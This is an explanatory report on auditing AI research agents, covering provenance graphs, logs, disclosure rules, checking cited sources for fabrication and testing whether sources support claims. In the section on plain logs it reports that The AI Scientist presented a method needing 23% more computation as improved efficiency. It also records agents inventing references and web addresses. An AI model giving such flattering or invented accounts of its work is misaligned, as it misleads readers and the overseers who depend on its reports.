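A PROV record can show that the agent used a source, but not whether the source supports the claim. In February 2026 Rasheed and colleagues proposed a standard called Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) that would also record this support. It uses a graph with three kinds of node: sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link between nodes has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each "supports" link also has a score *v* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the evidence entails the conclusion. The links leading back from a claim form its provenance path.

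Rasheed and colleagues define four measures:

- Provenance coverage = claims with a complete path ÷ all claims
- Provenance soundness = citation pairs with *v* above a threshold *τ* ÷ all citation pairs
- Contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports ÷ all conflicts between its sources
- Audit effort = minutes experts spend checking a sample of claims ÷ number of claims in the sample

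A citation pair is one claim together with one source it cites. Suppose the semaglutide report makes four claims, again with invented scores:

| Claim | Cited source | Score *v* |
|---|---|---|
| The drug costs 40% less in Country A | Country A's price list | 0.3 |
| The drug costs 40% less in Country A | Country B's price list | 0.3 |
| Trial patients lost about 12% of their weight | Trial report | 0.95 |
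| The drug lowers hospital spending | Cost study | 0.6 |
| Most health systems will save money | None | – |

Three of the four claims have a path back to a source, so coverage is 3/4, or 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the four citation pairs pass, so soundness is 2/4, or 0.5. Suppose the agent's sources also conflict on the price in Country B and on hospital spending, which a second cost study found had risen. If the report mentions only the disagreement about hospital spending, contradiction transparency is 1/2, or 0.5.

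In Rasheed and colleagues' example, soundness is 0.25 because one of four citation pairs passes. They describe this as one of four claims, but the example has only three claims and the formula counts pairs.

The semaglutide example shows weaknesses in the formulas. Neither price list alone entails a comparison between two countries, so the price claim counts as two failures even though the lists together support it. Scoring the two lists together would raise soundness from 0.5 to 1. This problem would be common because agents frequently combine several documents in one claim. Soundness also depends on the threshold. At 0.7, the claim about hospital spending would fail and soundness would drop to 0.25. Anyone publishing a soundness score should therefore state the threshold and how they obtained the values of *v*.

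Contradiction transparency can even be higher for a worse search. If the agent had never found the discounted price, only the conflict over hospital spending would remain, and the score would rise from 0.5 to 1 even though the reader would know no more than before.

Audit effort is the measure that matters most to the auditor. A provenance graph that cut each check from 40 minutes to 10 would shorten the 72 checks from 48 hours to 12. Nobody knows whether a graph would save that much, because AAR is a proposal and Rasheed and colleagues report no trial with auditors.

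### Are plain logs enough?

Rasheed and colleagues argue that logs alone are not enough for an audit, because a log records what ran but not why the agent took a result as support for a claim. Some engineers think logs are enough, since timestamped logs are easy to keep and most systems already produce them. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of a paper by The AI Scientist that aimed to train neural networks with less computing and no loss of accuracy. The new method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the manuscript presented this as improved efficiency. Outside evaluators spent hours in the code and logs working out what had happened.

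The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. The evidence was in the logs, where anyone comparing the stated aim with the measured cost could see the contradiction. The evaluators lacked a quick way to connect the two. A graph would have provided one, but if the same model had filled it in, the model might well have drawn a confident "supports" link from higher accuracy to better efficiency. An auditor would at least have had a specific link to reject. A graph also doesn't show whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer.

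Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log. They argue that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers may forbid customers to store it. They record eight fields, including the action the model proposed, any human approval, what actually ran, and what changed as a result. In one of their tests, a text search of a plain log for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search by field in the structured log returned only the relevant entry. The failures were artificial and the researchers wrote the queries themselves, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Still, labeled fields are much easier to add than a graph of reasoning, and they seem to provide a good part of the benefit.

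The other common objection is that graphs cost too much. Rasheed and colleagues answer with studies in which organizing a task as a graph made agents cheaper and more accurate. Those graphs helped agents do their work, so the studies are weak evidence about the cost of a graph built for auditors. Scoring is probably the expensive part. If a report has 300 claims and three sources per claim, someone has to judge 900 times whether a source supports a claim, or use a model that can be wrong. A producer could reasonably start with the dozen claims that the conclusion depends on.

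### Storage and confidentiality

The record takes little storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the full system used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. At about four bytes per token, the 130 billion output tokens of the Navier–Stokes run would take up roughly 520 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Page snapshots take more space in a normal run. Google's agent cites roughly 113 pages per query, which would need about 340 megabytes at 3 megabytes each.

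A complete trace raises confidentiality problems because it may contain patient data, unpublished ideas, or copies of paywalled articles. Jaradeh and Auer warn that just sending sensitive data to an outside model provider can breach European privacy law. Saving the trace creates another copy of that data to protect.

Encryption lets a producer show an auditor part of the record while keeping the rest private. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor looking into three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. The auditor can still confirm that those entries match the hashes published earlier. The scheme depends on cooperation, because the software derives the keys for each batch of events from one batch key, and a court that obtained that key could read the whole batch.

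A producer can also delete old material without breaking the chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, and it logs the erasure as a new entry. An auditor can still verify that an entry existed and what decision it recorded, but can't read the rest. For paywalled articles, a producer could keep the snapshot private and release the short quote, a stable identifier and the hash. An auditor with a subscription could then look up the quote in the published version.

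### What authors have to disclose

Rules for authors are far less demanding than any of this. The most prominent in mathematics is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 4,400 people have signed. It calls on authors to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers but does not specify its form. Under the declaration, human authors remain solely responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for complete and accurate citations to earlier work. They should also actively look for the sources that made a result possible, and state explicitly where they could not attribute an idea properly.

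A summary by Universiteit Leiden (2026) lists prompts among the things to disclose, but the declaration itself doesn't mention them. So an author could comply by naming the model while keeping every prompt private.

Many journals and publishers have their own guidelines, but the declaration's drafters expect these to keep changing, and reviewers don't apply a common standard. Ding and colleagues describe an interview study with researchers who had written papers about systems built on language models. The researchers disagreed about how much of their prompts, settings and model details to report, and reviewers varied in how skeptical they were. Ding and colleagues' own checklist is stricter. It has authors report how many attempts they made and how they chose among them, which is already reported for 67% of the systems in the sample. Ding and colleagues also propose that the evaluator be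 independent of the system that generated the result.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, starting in December 2027 for some uses. As Yue Zhao and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use.

Jaradeh and Auer state in their paper's "Declaration on Generative AI" that they used Gemini to reword text and check grammar, and a deep research tool to find more related work. They take full responsibility for the content. This is more disclosure than many readers get, but the declaration gives no model version, queries or dates, so a reader can't tell which references the tool found.

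## Finding the sources the system cites

An expert reading an AI report will often find a reference they have never seen. That isn't suspicious in itself, since an agent that reads hundreds of documents may well find work that a specialist has missed. The source could be real but obscure, real but wrongly described, or a web page that has gone offline. The reference could also be fabricated, meaning the cited work does not exist. Telling these apart takes an orderly search, because a lookup that failed for technical reasons can easily look like one that found nothing.

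### How to search for one source

The first three steps below follow the method of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which checked the reference lists of 50 papers.

1. Open the identifier. Many references include a DOI, a permanent code that leads to a publication's current address, or a number from arXiv, a large archive of preprints.
2. Compare the title and authors registered under that identifier with those in the reference. A working identifier can belong to a different paper. Authors also rename preprints, so the title of the first version is worth checking too.
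3. If that doesn't settle it, search for the title in Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, in OpenAlex, an open index that also covers works without a Crossref DOI, and in arXiv. Then try the first author's name and any unusual word in the title separately, because an error in one field can hide the record.
4. For a web page, try the Wayback Machine, a public archive of dated copies, and pick the copy closest to the date of the run.
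5. Look in the trace for the system's own snapshot and for the search result that led to the page. If a search tool returned the address, the agent didn't make it up.
6. Ask people. A librarian can search catalogs that web searches miss and can order a scan, the named author can say whether the work exists, and someone who reads the source's language can search under its original title.

Most references need only the first three steps. In İlter's audit, a program confirmed 93% of the references that way. The later steps take longer, so an auditor should use them first on the sources behind the decisive claims.

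### Keeping "not found" apart from "not checked"

İlter's program gave each of 9,281 references exactly one outcome. The percentages measure how similar two titles are, letter by letter.

| Outcome | Meaning | References |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The identifier or a title search leads to the cited work | 8,645 |
| Partial match | The closest title is 50–85% similar | 277 |
| Grey literature | A web page, dataset, piece of software or similar item | 261 |
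| Metadata error | The work exists, but the identifier fails or belongs to another work | 41 |
| Not found | Every lookup ran, and no title was even 50% similar | 37 |
| Identifier mismatch | The identifier leads to another work, and the cited title turns up nowhere | 12 |
| Not checked | A lookup failed, or the entry had too little text to search | 8 |

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions, shows why the last row matters. Its first check treated temporary refusals from overloaded databases as missing records, which overstated the number of fabricated identifiers more than tenfold. After the failed lookups were repeated, only about 35 of 4,863 identifiers (0.7%) turned out to be fabricated.

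The seven outcomes do not include "fabricated." İlter called a reference fabricated only after searching by hand and finding no publication with the cited title and authors. Any parts of the reference that could be traced also had to belong to different real works.

Other definitions of a hallucinated reference vary. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, requires verifiably false information, so leaving out an author or a journal doesn't count. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, separates references to works that don't exist from references to real works with errors such as a wrong venue. It notes that the machine-learning conference ICLR put both in one category in 2026, while ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining them.

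Wrongly calling a reference fabricated can seriously harm an author. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, reports that arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper without checking what a language model wrote, and that it counts fabricated references as evidence of this. An auditor who can't find a source should therefore report which searches they ran and when, and call the source "fabricated" only if they have positive evidence that it is.

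### Dead and invented web addresses

Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited in their answers to 100 research queries. If an address didn't open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had never stored a copy, they counted the address as invented.

| System | Did not open | Apparently never existed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
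| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

About two-thirds of the dead addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent had once led to real pages. The archive had no copy of any dead address from the four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which suggests that the models produced those addresses from memory rather than from a search.

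The failure rate also varies by subject. On a second set of questions, 17.4% of the addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited in healthcare and medicine didn't open, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but their method can also overcount. It treats a real page as invented if the page has gone offline and the archive never copied it. Many publishers' sites also block automated visitors. When the researchers used a real browser to revisit 600 addresses that their checking tool couldn't classify, 89% led to a live page or to a working site that blocked access. An auditor should also try a real browser before calling an address dead.

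That tool, urlhealth, is 83 lines of code that an AI system can call while it writes. With it, the share of addresses that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, another table in the same paper, which covers every address the models proposed, still classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's as probably invented. The tool also couldn't classify about 10–20% of addresses. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still bad.

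All these models are now old. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) applied the same method to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using conversations donated by users and tests of newer models. Only 1–2% of cited addresses appeared to be invented. Even this figure probably includes real pages that the archive missed, because some of these addresses came from the search tools' own results, and a search engine is unlikely to return a page that never existed. However, these chatbots cited only a handful of sources per answer, and deep research agents cite far more.

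Newer deep research agents differ widely in how often they invent references. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven agents to find papers from before 2005 on how calcium binds to a heart protein, then checked every reference by hand. The agents from OpenAI (GPT-5.5), Anthropic (Opus 4.8), Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro), Mistral and Edison invented none in five runs each. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 references, and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. Of Qwen's 33 real references, 31 had mistakes in the authors, year or journal.

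A model's maker is a poor predictor of this risk. In the biomedical test, 99.6% of the identifiers from Qwen3.6, a slightly older model in the same family, were real. The exception in that test was GLM-5.1, at 84.7%, and most of the identifiers it invented were registration numbers for clinical trials. An auditor should check a batch of references from any system before relying on a published rate for it.

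### How 17% became 0.14%

In January 2026, İlter released a first version of the audit, which covered 50 survey papers on language models. It reported that 17.0% of their citations led to nothing and presented this as evidence of widespread fabrication. A reader then asked how the figure fitted the paper's breakdown of failures. İlter rechecked the data and in November published a correction withdrawing the result.

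The original program read references from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF can delete the space after a DOI, and the program then treated the DOI and the next few words as one identifier, which did not resolve. This explains 116 of the 154 citations it labeled broken links. The program also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references, and it extracted no citations at all from 16 of the 50 papers.

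In all, it had classified 939 citations as untraceable. When İlter compared them with the authors' original files, 652 led straight to the cited work and 208 did not correspond to any reference. None of the remaining 79 was fabricated either.

For the new audit, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files. The program could check 9,012 scholarly references, and 326 of them needed a second search and a manual verdict. Of the 9,012, thirteen were fabricated, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Another four remained unresolved, and counting them as fabricated would raise the rate to 0.19%.

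The program was still bad at finding the 13. It flagged 49 references as candidates, 37 because it couldn't find the cited work and 12 because the identifier led to a different work.

| | Fabricated | Not shown to be fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 44 | 49 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 8,955 | 8,963 |
| Total | 13 | 8,999 | 9,012 |

Only five of the 49 flagged citations were fabricated. Another eight fabrications were among the partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real works. Reporting all 49 as fabricated would have overstated the rate almost fourfold and still missed most of the 13 real cases. An auditor therefore has to read the partial matches as well as the flagged citations.

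The corrected figure also has weaknesses. The first pass compared titles but not authors, so a reference with a real title and invented authors could have passed as verified. An AI assistant, Claude, helped prepare the manual verdicts, and no second person checked them independently. For 280 of the 326, İlter relied on the record already found and on general knowledge, without a separate search. The rate also describes papers that researchers put their names to, so it can't substitute for the error rate of an agent's report.

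Eleven of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so finding one in a report is a good reason to check every other reference in it.

### References assembled from real parts

Nine of the 13 were chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One of them cites a paper on a method called ContrastiveMix:

| | As cited | The real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Method | ContrastiveMix | ContrastiveMix |
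| Subject | Understanding multilingual speech | Searching across languages |
| Authors | Lin, Chen and Liu | Do, Lee and Hwang |
| Venue | NAACL 2024, long paper | NAACL 2024, short paper |

A reader who searches for the name will find a real paper at the right conference and may stop there. Two chimeric references were even harder to catch because they carried the correct arXiv number of the work they distorted. One was for Self-Refine, a well-known 2023 paper, but had an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the number seems to confirm the reference, so a reader has to compare the authors and full title to find the errors.

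Software can make the comparison, with mixed results. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that succeeded mostly by comparing authors, since fabricated references tended to have plausible titles but authors who matched no real paper. But the test included only fabricated references, so it couldn't measure how many genuine ones the tool would flag.

In İlter's audit, the category for similar titles with different authors held 67 references. Only four of these were fabricated, and two of those four were chimeric. Five other chimeric references had titles too altered for the search to find the real work, so there were no authors to compare.

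A person can often do better by searching for the one distinctive name in a title. Reading the whole reference list also helps. In one of the two worst papers, the same two invented co-authors appeared on two references. The other paper credited real AI systems to authors with generic names such as "Smith, George" and "Huang, Lisa".

Patterns like these make it less likely that the errors are unrelated human mistakes, but they don't prove that a language model wrote the references. A person citing papers from memory could make similar errors, and so could reference software that had imported bad records.

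### What automatic checkers miss

Several free tools can check a whole reference list. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references they had already checked by hand. Seventy-one of the references were sound, and 33 had problems ranging from a wrong DOI to a work that nobody could verify.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
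|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Suppose a report has 100 references, two of them bad. At these rates, RefChecker would probably flag both, along with about 50 sound ones. The flags wouldn't show which references are bad, but the auditor could set aside the 48 unflagged ones with little risk. HalluCiteChecker would flag only about 28 sound references but would miss a bad one almost half the time. The test was small, and the tools might do better on cleaner files, since some of the mistakes came from misreading PDFs.

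Tay ran a similar check on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two search tools built for academic literature. The checker flagged seven, but all seven references were real. Some had no DOI, some had changed title between versions, and one was missing a word from its title ("Unseen" instead of "Cite Unseen").

These search tools seldom invent references because ordinary code, rather than the language model, can confirm that each cited record was among those retrieved. Tay points out that this protection fails if the index includes records of fake papers. A database entry is therefore weaker evidence that a work exists than the work itself, so an auditor should open the text whenever possible. The auditor also needs the text to check whether it supports the claim.

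### Fabricated references in published papers

Agents also read papers that already contain fabricated references. The best-known count comes from an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, which covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), from the lead author's school, reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406 for the same audit, apparently because someone swapped two digits. Badalova and Mayr also report 4,046.

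An audit found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit used AI to separate fabrications from formatting errors. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that many details of the method were missing.

The count is probably low because the audit tested only the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number. It left out roughly 28 million that had neither, and an invented work is less likely to have one.

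Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this restriction in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by looking up titles. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had kept some references from matching any known title long before language models existed, so the researchers treated the earlier failure rate as normal and counted only the excess. They estimate 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across PubMed Central and three preprint archives. This method can estimate a total but can't identify which unmatched references are fabricated.

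### Real sources that are hard to find

A source that is hard to find is often real. In İlter's audit, 19 of the references that needed manual review were genuine works that none of the databases listed. Databases often omit workshop papers, theses and technical reports, so the auditor should look for these in the university's repository, on the workshop's page or on the authors' websites. Two other references had numbers that look like DOIs on the site of the publisher ACM, but ACM never registered them, so they can't resolve.

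Paywalls can keep an auditor, as well as the AI system, from reading a cited source. Romanov and colleagues found that 37% of the real papers their agents cited were closed or behind a paywall. They built their comparison set from the papers behind a 2006 review, but could get only 18 of the 19. An auditor who can't get a source should record it as "not checked", give the reason, and request a copy through a library. Even when the abstract is free, it rarely contains the figure or condition that the report relies on.

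Many of the papers in that set dated from the 1980s and used terms that have since changed, so a search using current terms can miss them. Two were available only as page images, and the software that converted them to text garbled the exponents. A misread exponent can change a value tenfold or more, so the auditor should read the number from the page image.

Works in other languages cause many false alarms, because a report may give an English translation of a title that the database lists only in Japanese or Russian, or may spell the author's name differently. The journal, year, volume and page number are less likely than the title to change in translation, so it makes sense to search by those first. If that fails, or if the claim depends on the exact wording, the auditor needs someone who reads the language, since a translation by the system that wrote the report would not be an independent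 check.

Writing to the named author can quickly settle whether a cited work exists. In 2025 a paper in a Springer Nature journal cited a nonexistent work under the name of Ivan Oransky, a founder of Retraction Watch, who could say that he hadn't written it. An author who confirms that a work is real may also send a copy. The lack of a reply proves nothing, especially when the paper is decades old.

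An obscure reference can be worth tracking down, because it may be the most valuable part of a report. In the Gemini project, eight Erdős problems that had been treated as unsolved turned out to have published solutions. A mathematician who rejected every unfamiliar citation would have missed those solutions.

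## Checking that the sources support the claims

After getting the text of a cited source, the auditor should compare it with the claim, because a source can be real and relevant and still not support the sentence that cites it.

One report in Huang and colleagues' study cited a paper on students learning a second language. The report said that positive emotions like hope and enjoyment correlated with higher engagement (r = 0.798, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), while negative emotions such as anxiety reduced participation. The paper supports neither half of that sentence. It treated the students' emotions as a single measure, without separating positive from negative, and 0.798 is the correlation between that measure and emotional engagement. Because the paper is real, covers the right subject, and contains the figure, someone who opened it and searched for "0.798" could easily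 have accepted the claim.

### From a sentence to a verdict

1. Split the sentence into claims. The one above makes two, about positive and negative emotions.
2. Find the passage. A citation usually leads to a whole paper, so the auditor has to find the sentence, table or figure that the claim rests on, and read enough around it to learn who took part and what the researchers measured.
3. Ask whether the passage entails the claim. Common problems are a changed unit, a correlation turned into a cause, a dropped qualifier, and a result from one experiment attached to another.
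4. Record a verdict, with the words that justify it.
5. Search beyond the report's own sources, at least for the decisive claims.

Huang and colleagues use three verdicts. A sentence is "supported" if sources back every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. It is "contradictory" if a reliable source refutes any part and nothing equally strong supports that part. It is "inconclusive" if some part has neither support nor a refutation. Their expert marked the sentence about emotions "contradictory", though "inconclusive" might have been fairer, since the study never compared the two kinds of emotion. When they score AI checkers, they merge "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". This avoids disputes over which of the two labels fits, but hides the difference between a false claim and one that nobody has tested.

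Partial support should have its own label. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether each cited source gave its claim full, partial or no support, in 100 reports from each of four systems. The paper gives the share of citations with full support and an average score that counts full support as 1, partial as 0 and none as −1. Subtracting the average from the full-support share gives the share with no support, and the remaining citations have partial support.

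| System (2025) | Citations checked per report | Full support | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 109 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 117 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 25 | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 78 | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's agent had the most citations that fully supported their claims, but also the most that gave no support. Gemini's had the fewest that gave no support. An auditor can often repair a partly supported claim by restoring a qualifier, while a citation that gives no support leaves the claim without evidence. Small differences between systems mean little here, because the model's average score for a report differed from the human experts' by 0.29 on a scale two points wide.

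### Matching citations against support

Sometimes a report cites the wrong source when another one on its own list would have supported the claim. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, catch this by filling in two grids for every report, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix has a 1 wherever a statement cites a source. The support matrix has a 1 wherever a source supports a statement, cited or not. This invented example lays one on top of the other:

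| | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | cited, supports | supports | – |
| Statement 2 | – | cited | supports |
| Statement 3 | supports | – | cited, supports |
| Statement 4 | cited | – | – |

Two measures come from comparing the grids:

- Citation accuracy = citations that lead to a supporting source ÷ all citations = 2/4, or 50%
- Citation thoroughness = citations that lead to a supporting source ÷ all cases of support = 2/5, or 40%

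Statement 2 has the wrong citation, and source C would repair it. No source on the list supports statement 4.

Three more measures describe the sources: the share of listed sources that the report never cites (none here), the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports (1/4), and the share of sources needed to cover every supported statement (2/3, since A and C are enough). The last three describe the text: the share of statements that address the question, whether the answer to a debate question gives only one side, and whether a one-sided answer also expresses the highest level of confidence.

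The researchers asked each system 303 questions through its public website. Of these, 168 were about debated topics, and experts in various fields contributed the other 135. The results date from August 27, 2025.

| Deep research agent | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
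| YouChat ARI | 0% | 62.9% | 39.3% | 96.8% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

GPT-5's agent had the best citation accuracy, but a fifth of its citations still didn't support the statement. YouChat ARI listed about 199 sources per answer, but 63% of its relevant statements weren't supported by any of them.

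There are several reasons to treat these figures as rough. A language model made the support judgments, and on 100 test cases its correlation with human judgments was only 0.62. The researchers left out the roughly 15% of web addresses that the software couldn't read, some of them behind paywalls, so a statement with no other support probably counted as unsupported. Some of the numbers also look wrong. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in their results table and 40.3% in their text. For both GPT-5 and YouChat ARI, the share of all statements that are relevant and the share of relevant statements that are unsupported add up to exactly 100%, which would be an odd coincidence for shares of different totals.

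The systems are also more than a year old. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence in reports from newer systems on a scale from 0 to 100. ChatGPT's deep research agent running GPT-6 scored 86.1, Claude Opus 5 scored 69.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46.1. These ratings combine the quality of sources with how well those sources support the claims, and they depend partly on how each report compares with the others. They can't show how much citation accuracy has changed since 2025, though systems evidently still differ a lot. The automated judge also agreed with people about evidence on only 58.75% of 80 pairs of reports, the lowest agreement of the five dimensions it rated.

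### Claims with no citation

Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so a checker that looks only at cited sentences skips many claims that readers would assume have a source. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, addresses this by sorting claims into six types. Type A claims carry their own citation. Types B and C have no citation but depend on an earlier sentence that does, either in the same paragraph or in a previous one. Types D to F cover remarks about the report's structure, internal statements, and claims whose source no one could identify from the report.

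For each sentence, a language model identifies the earlier sentences that it depends on and collects their citations:

sources to check = the sentence's own citations + the citations of the sentences it depends on

Their example is a report on solar cells. One sentence cites a source for laboratory efficiencies above 45%. The next attributes the increase to layering different semiconductors, and the next paragraph adds that solar farms will need less land. Both claims inherit the citation, but that doesn't count as support. The checker still has to find each claim in the source, and if the source covers only laboratory cells, the claim about land should fail.

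The report then states that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. That sentence has no citation to inherit, so the checker skips it, although it is probably the claim a reader would most want checked. An auditor can list the skipped claims and search for evidence on them independently.

The model makes mistakes at each stage. In the low-cost setup that Han and colleagues chose, it found 91% of the claims that human annotators had identified. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 79 out of 100 for separating checkable claims from the rest and 87 for judging support. A claim that the model misses or misclassifies at an early stage never gets a verdict.

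### Why synthesis fails most often

The most important sentences in a report often combine several findings, and sentences that do this are also the least reliable. The clearest figures are for Kosmos, an Edison Scientific system that analyzes a dataset, reads about 1,500 papers per run, and cites code or a paper for every statement. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts judge 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

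| Type of statement | What the expert did | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Searched the literature | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the conclusion followed | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 77%. The experts also didn't see Kosmos's citations, so the figures measure whether statements were accurate, not whether the cited source supported them.

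Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos's interpretations suffer because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. In one case, it found that the polyunsaturated share of a type of membrane fat was 31.0% in the brains of cooled mice and 30.0% in those of mice kept warm. Kosmos concluded that the animals were remodeling their membranes to adapt to the cold, which wouldn't follow even if both percentages were correct. The expert rejected the conclusion because the difference might be too small to matter, and because untreated mice fell in between and didn't differ from either group.

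A synthesis is also hard to check because there is often no source passage to compare it with. It can fail because one of its premises is wrong or because the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The 57.9% covers only the second kind of failure, since the experts were told to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct. If an interpretation rested on two data results, each independently 85.5% likely to be right, the chance that both results and the interpretation were right would be about 42%.

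It helps to write out the premises and the conclusion separately. If the conclusion is that semaglutide will save health systems money, the auditor can check each premise against its source, then look for unstated assumptions the conclusion depends on, such as patients continuing to take the drug.

### When the source is wrong

Even a claim that matches its source perfectly can be false, because the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

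Huang and colleagues describe a claim, supported by research from 2011, that ADHD drugs don't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Newer studies with longer follow-up, including one from 2024, found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. These studies covered a wider range of conditions, such as high blood pressure, so the older finding about serious events may still be correct. An auditor who found both the older and newer research would need to narrow the claim, not just replace the old study with the new one.

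A source can also be wrong about another source. One report in the same study stated that some researchers had proposed training reward models, which score text, especially for long documents. The paper it cited does describe earlier work that way, and an AI checker accepted the claim. The human expert checked the earlier work and found that the researchers had used existing language models as judges instead of training such a model.

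A claim can also be true when its cited source doesn't support it. Another report stated that 75% of US participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The press release it cited mentions neither the trial nor the figure, but other studies had found similar preferences, so the general point may well be true.

The support check is still useful. It catches misreadings like the one about students' emotions, and it is usually quicker than searching the wider literature. For decisive claims the auditor should do both. Huang and colleagues built an AI checker whose method a person could also follow. It reads the whole report for context, plans several searches, and summarizes what it finds. It then searches each document for specific details, because a summary often leaves out the condition that determines whether a claim is true, and runs more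 searches if the evidence is thin. With GPT-4.1 it judged 83.4% of the test claims correctly, at about $1.16 per claim. Older checkers, which mostly compare claims with short search excerpts, reached 58.5% at best.

### Experts as judges of disputes

People find this wider check hard even in their own specialty. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who each had at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the field. The students wrote research questions, received reports from three deep research agents, and each chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set had 15 reports, which implies only five students.

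The researchers hid 143 claims whose answers they knew among the 621 claims. They made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence, such as swapping two papers' findings or calling one of several factors the primary one. The other 23 were narrow claims that a language model and a person had both checked against the cited source. The experts knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

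Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. In three further rounds, they saw the verdicts and evidence of AI checkers, each stronger than the last, and decided whether to change their answers. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The extra rounds took about a third of the total time because fewer claims needed work each time.

The published percentages for the first of these AI-assisted rounds convert into the following counts:

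| Before the round | Hidden claims | Expert right afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

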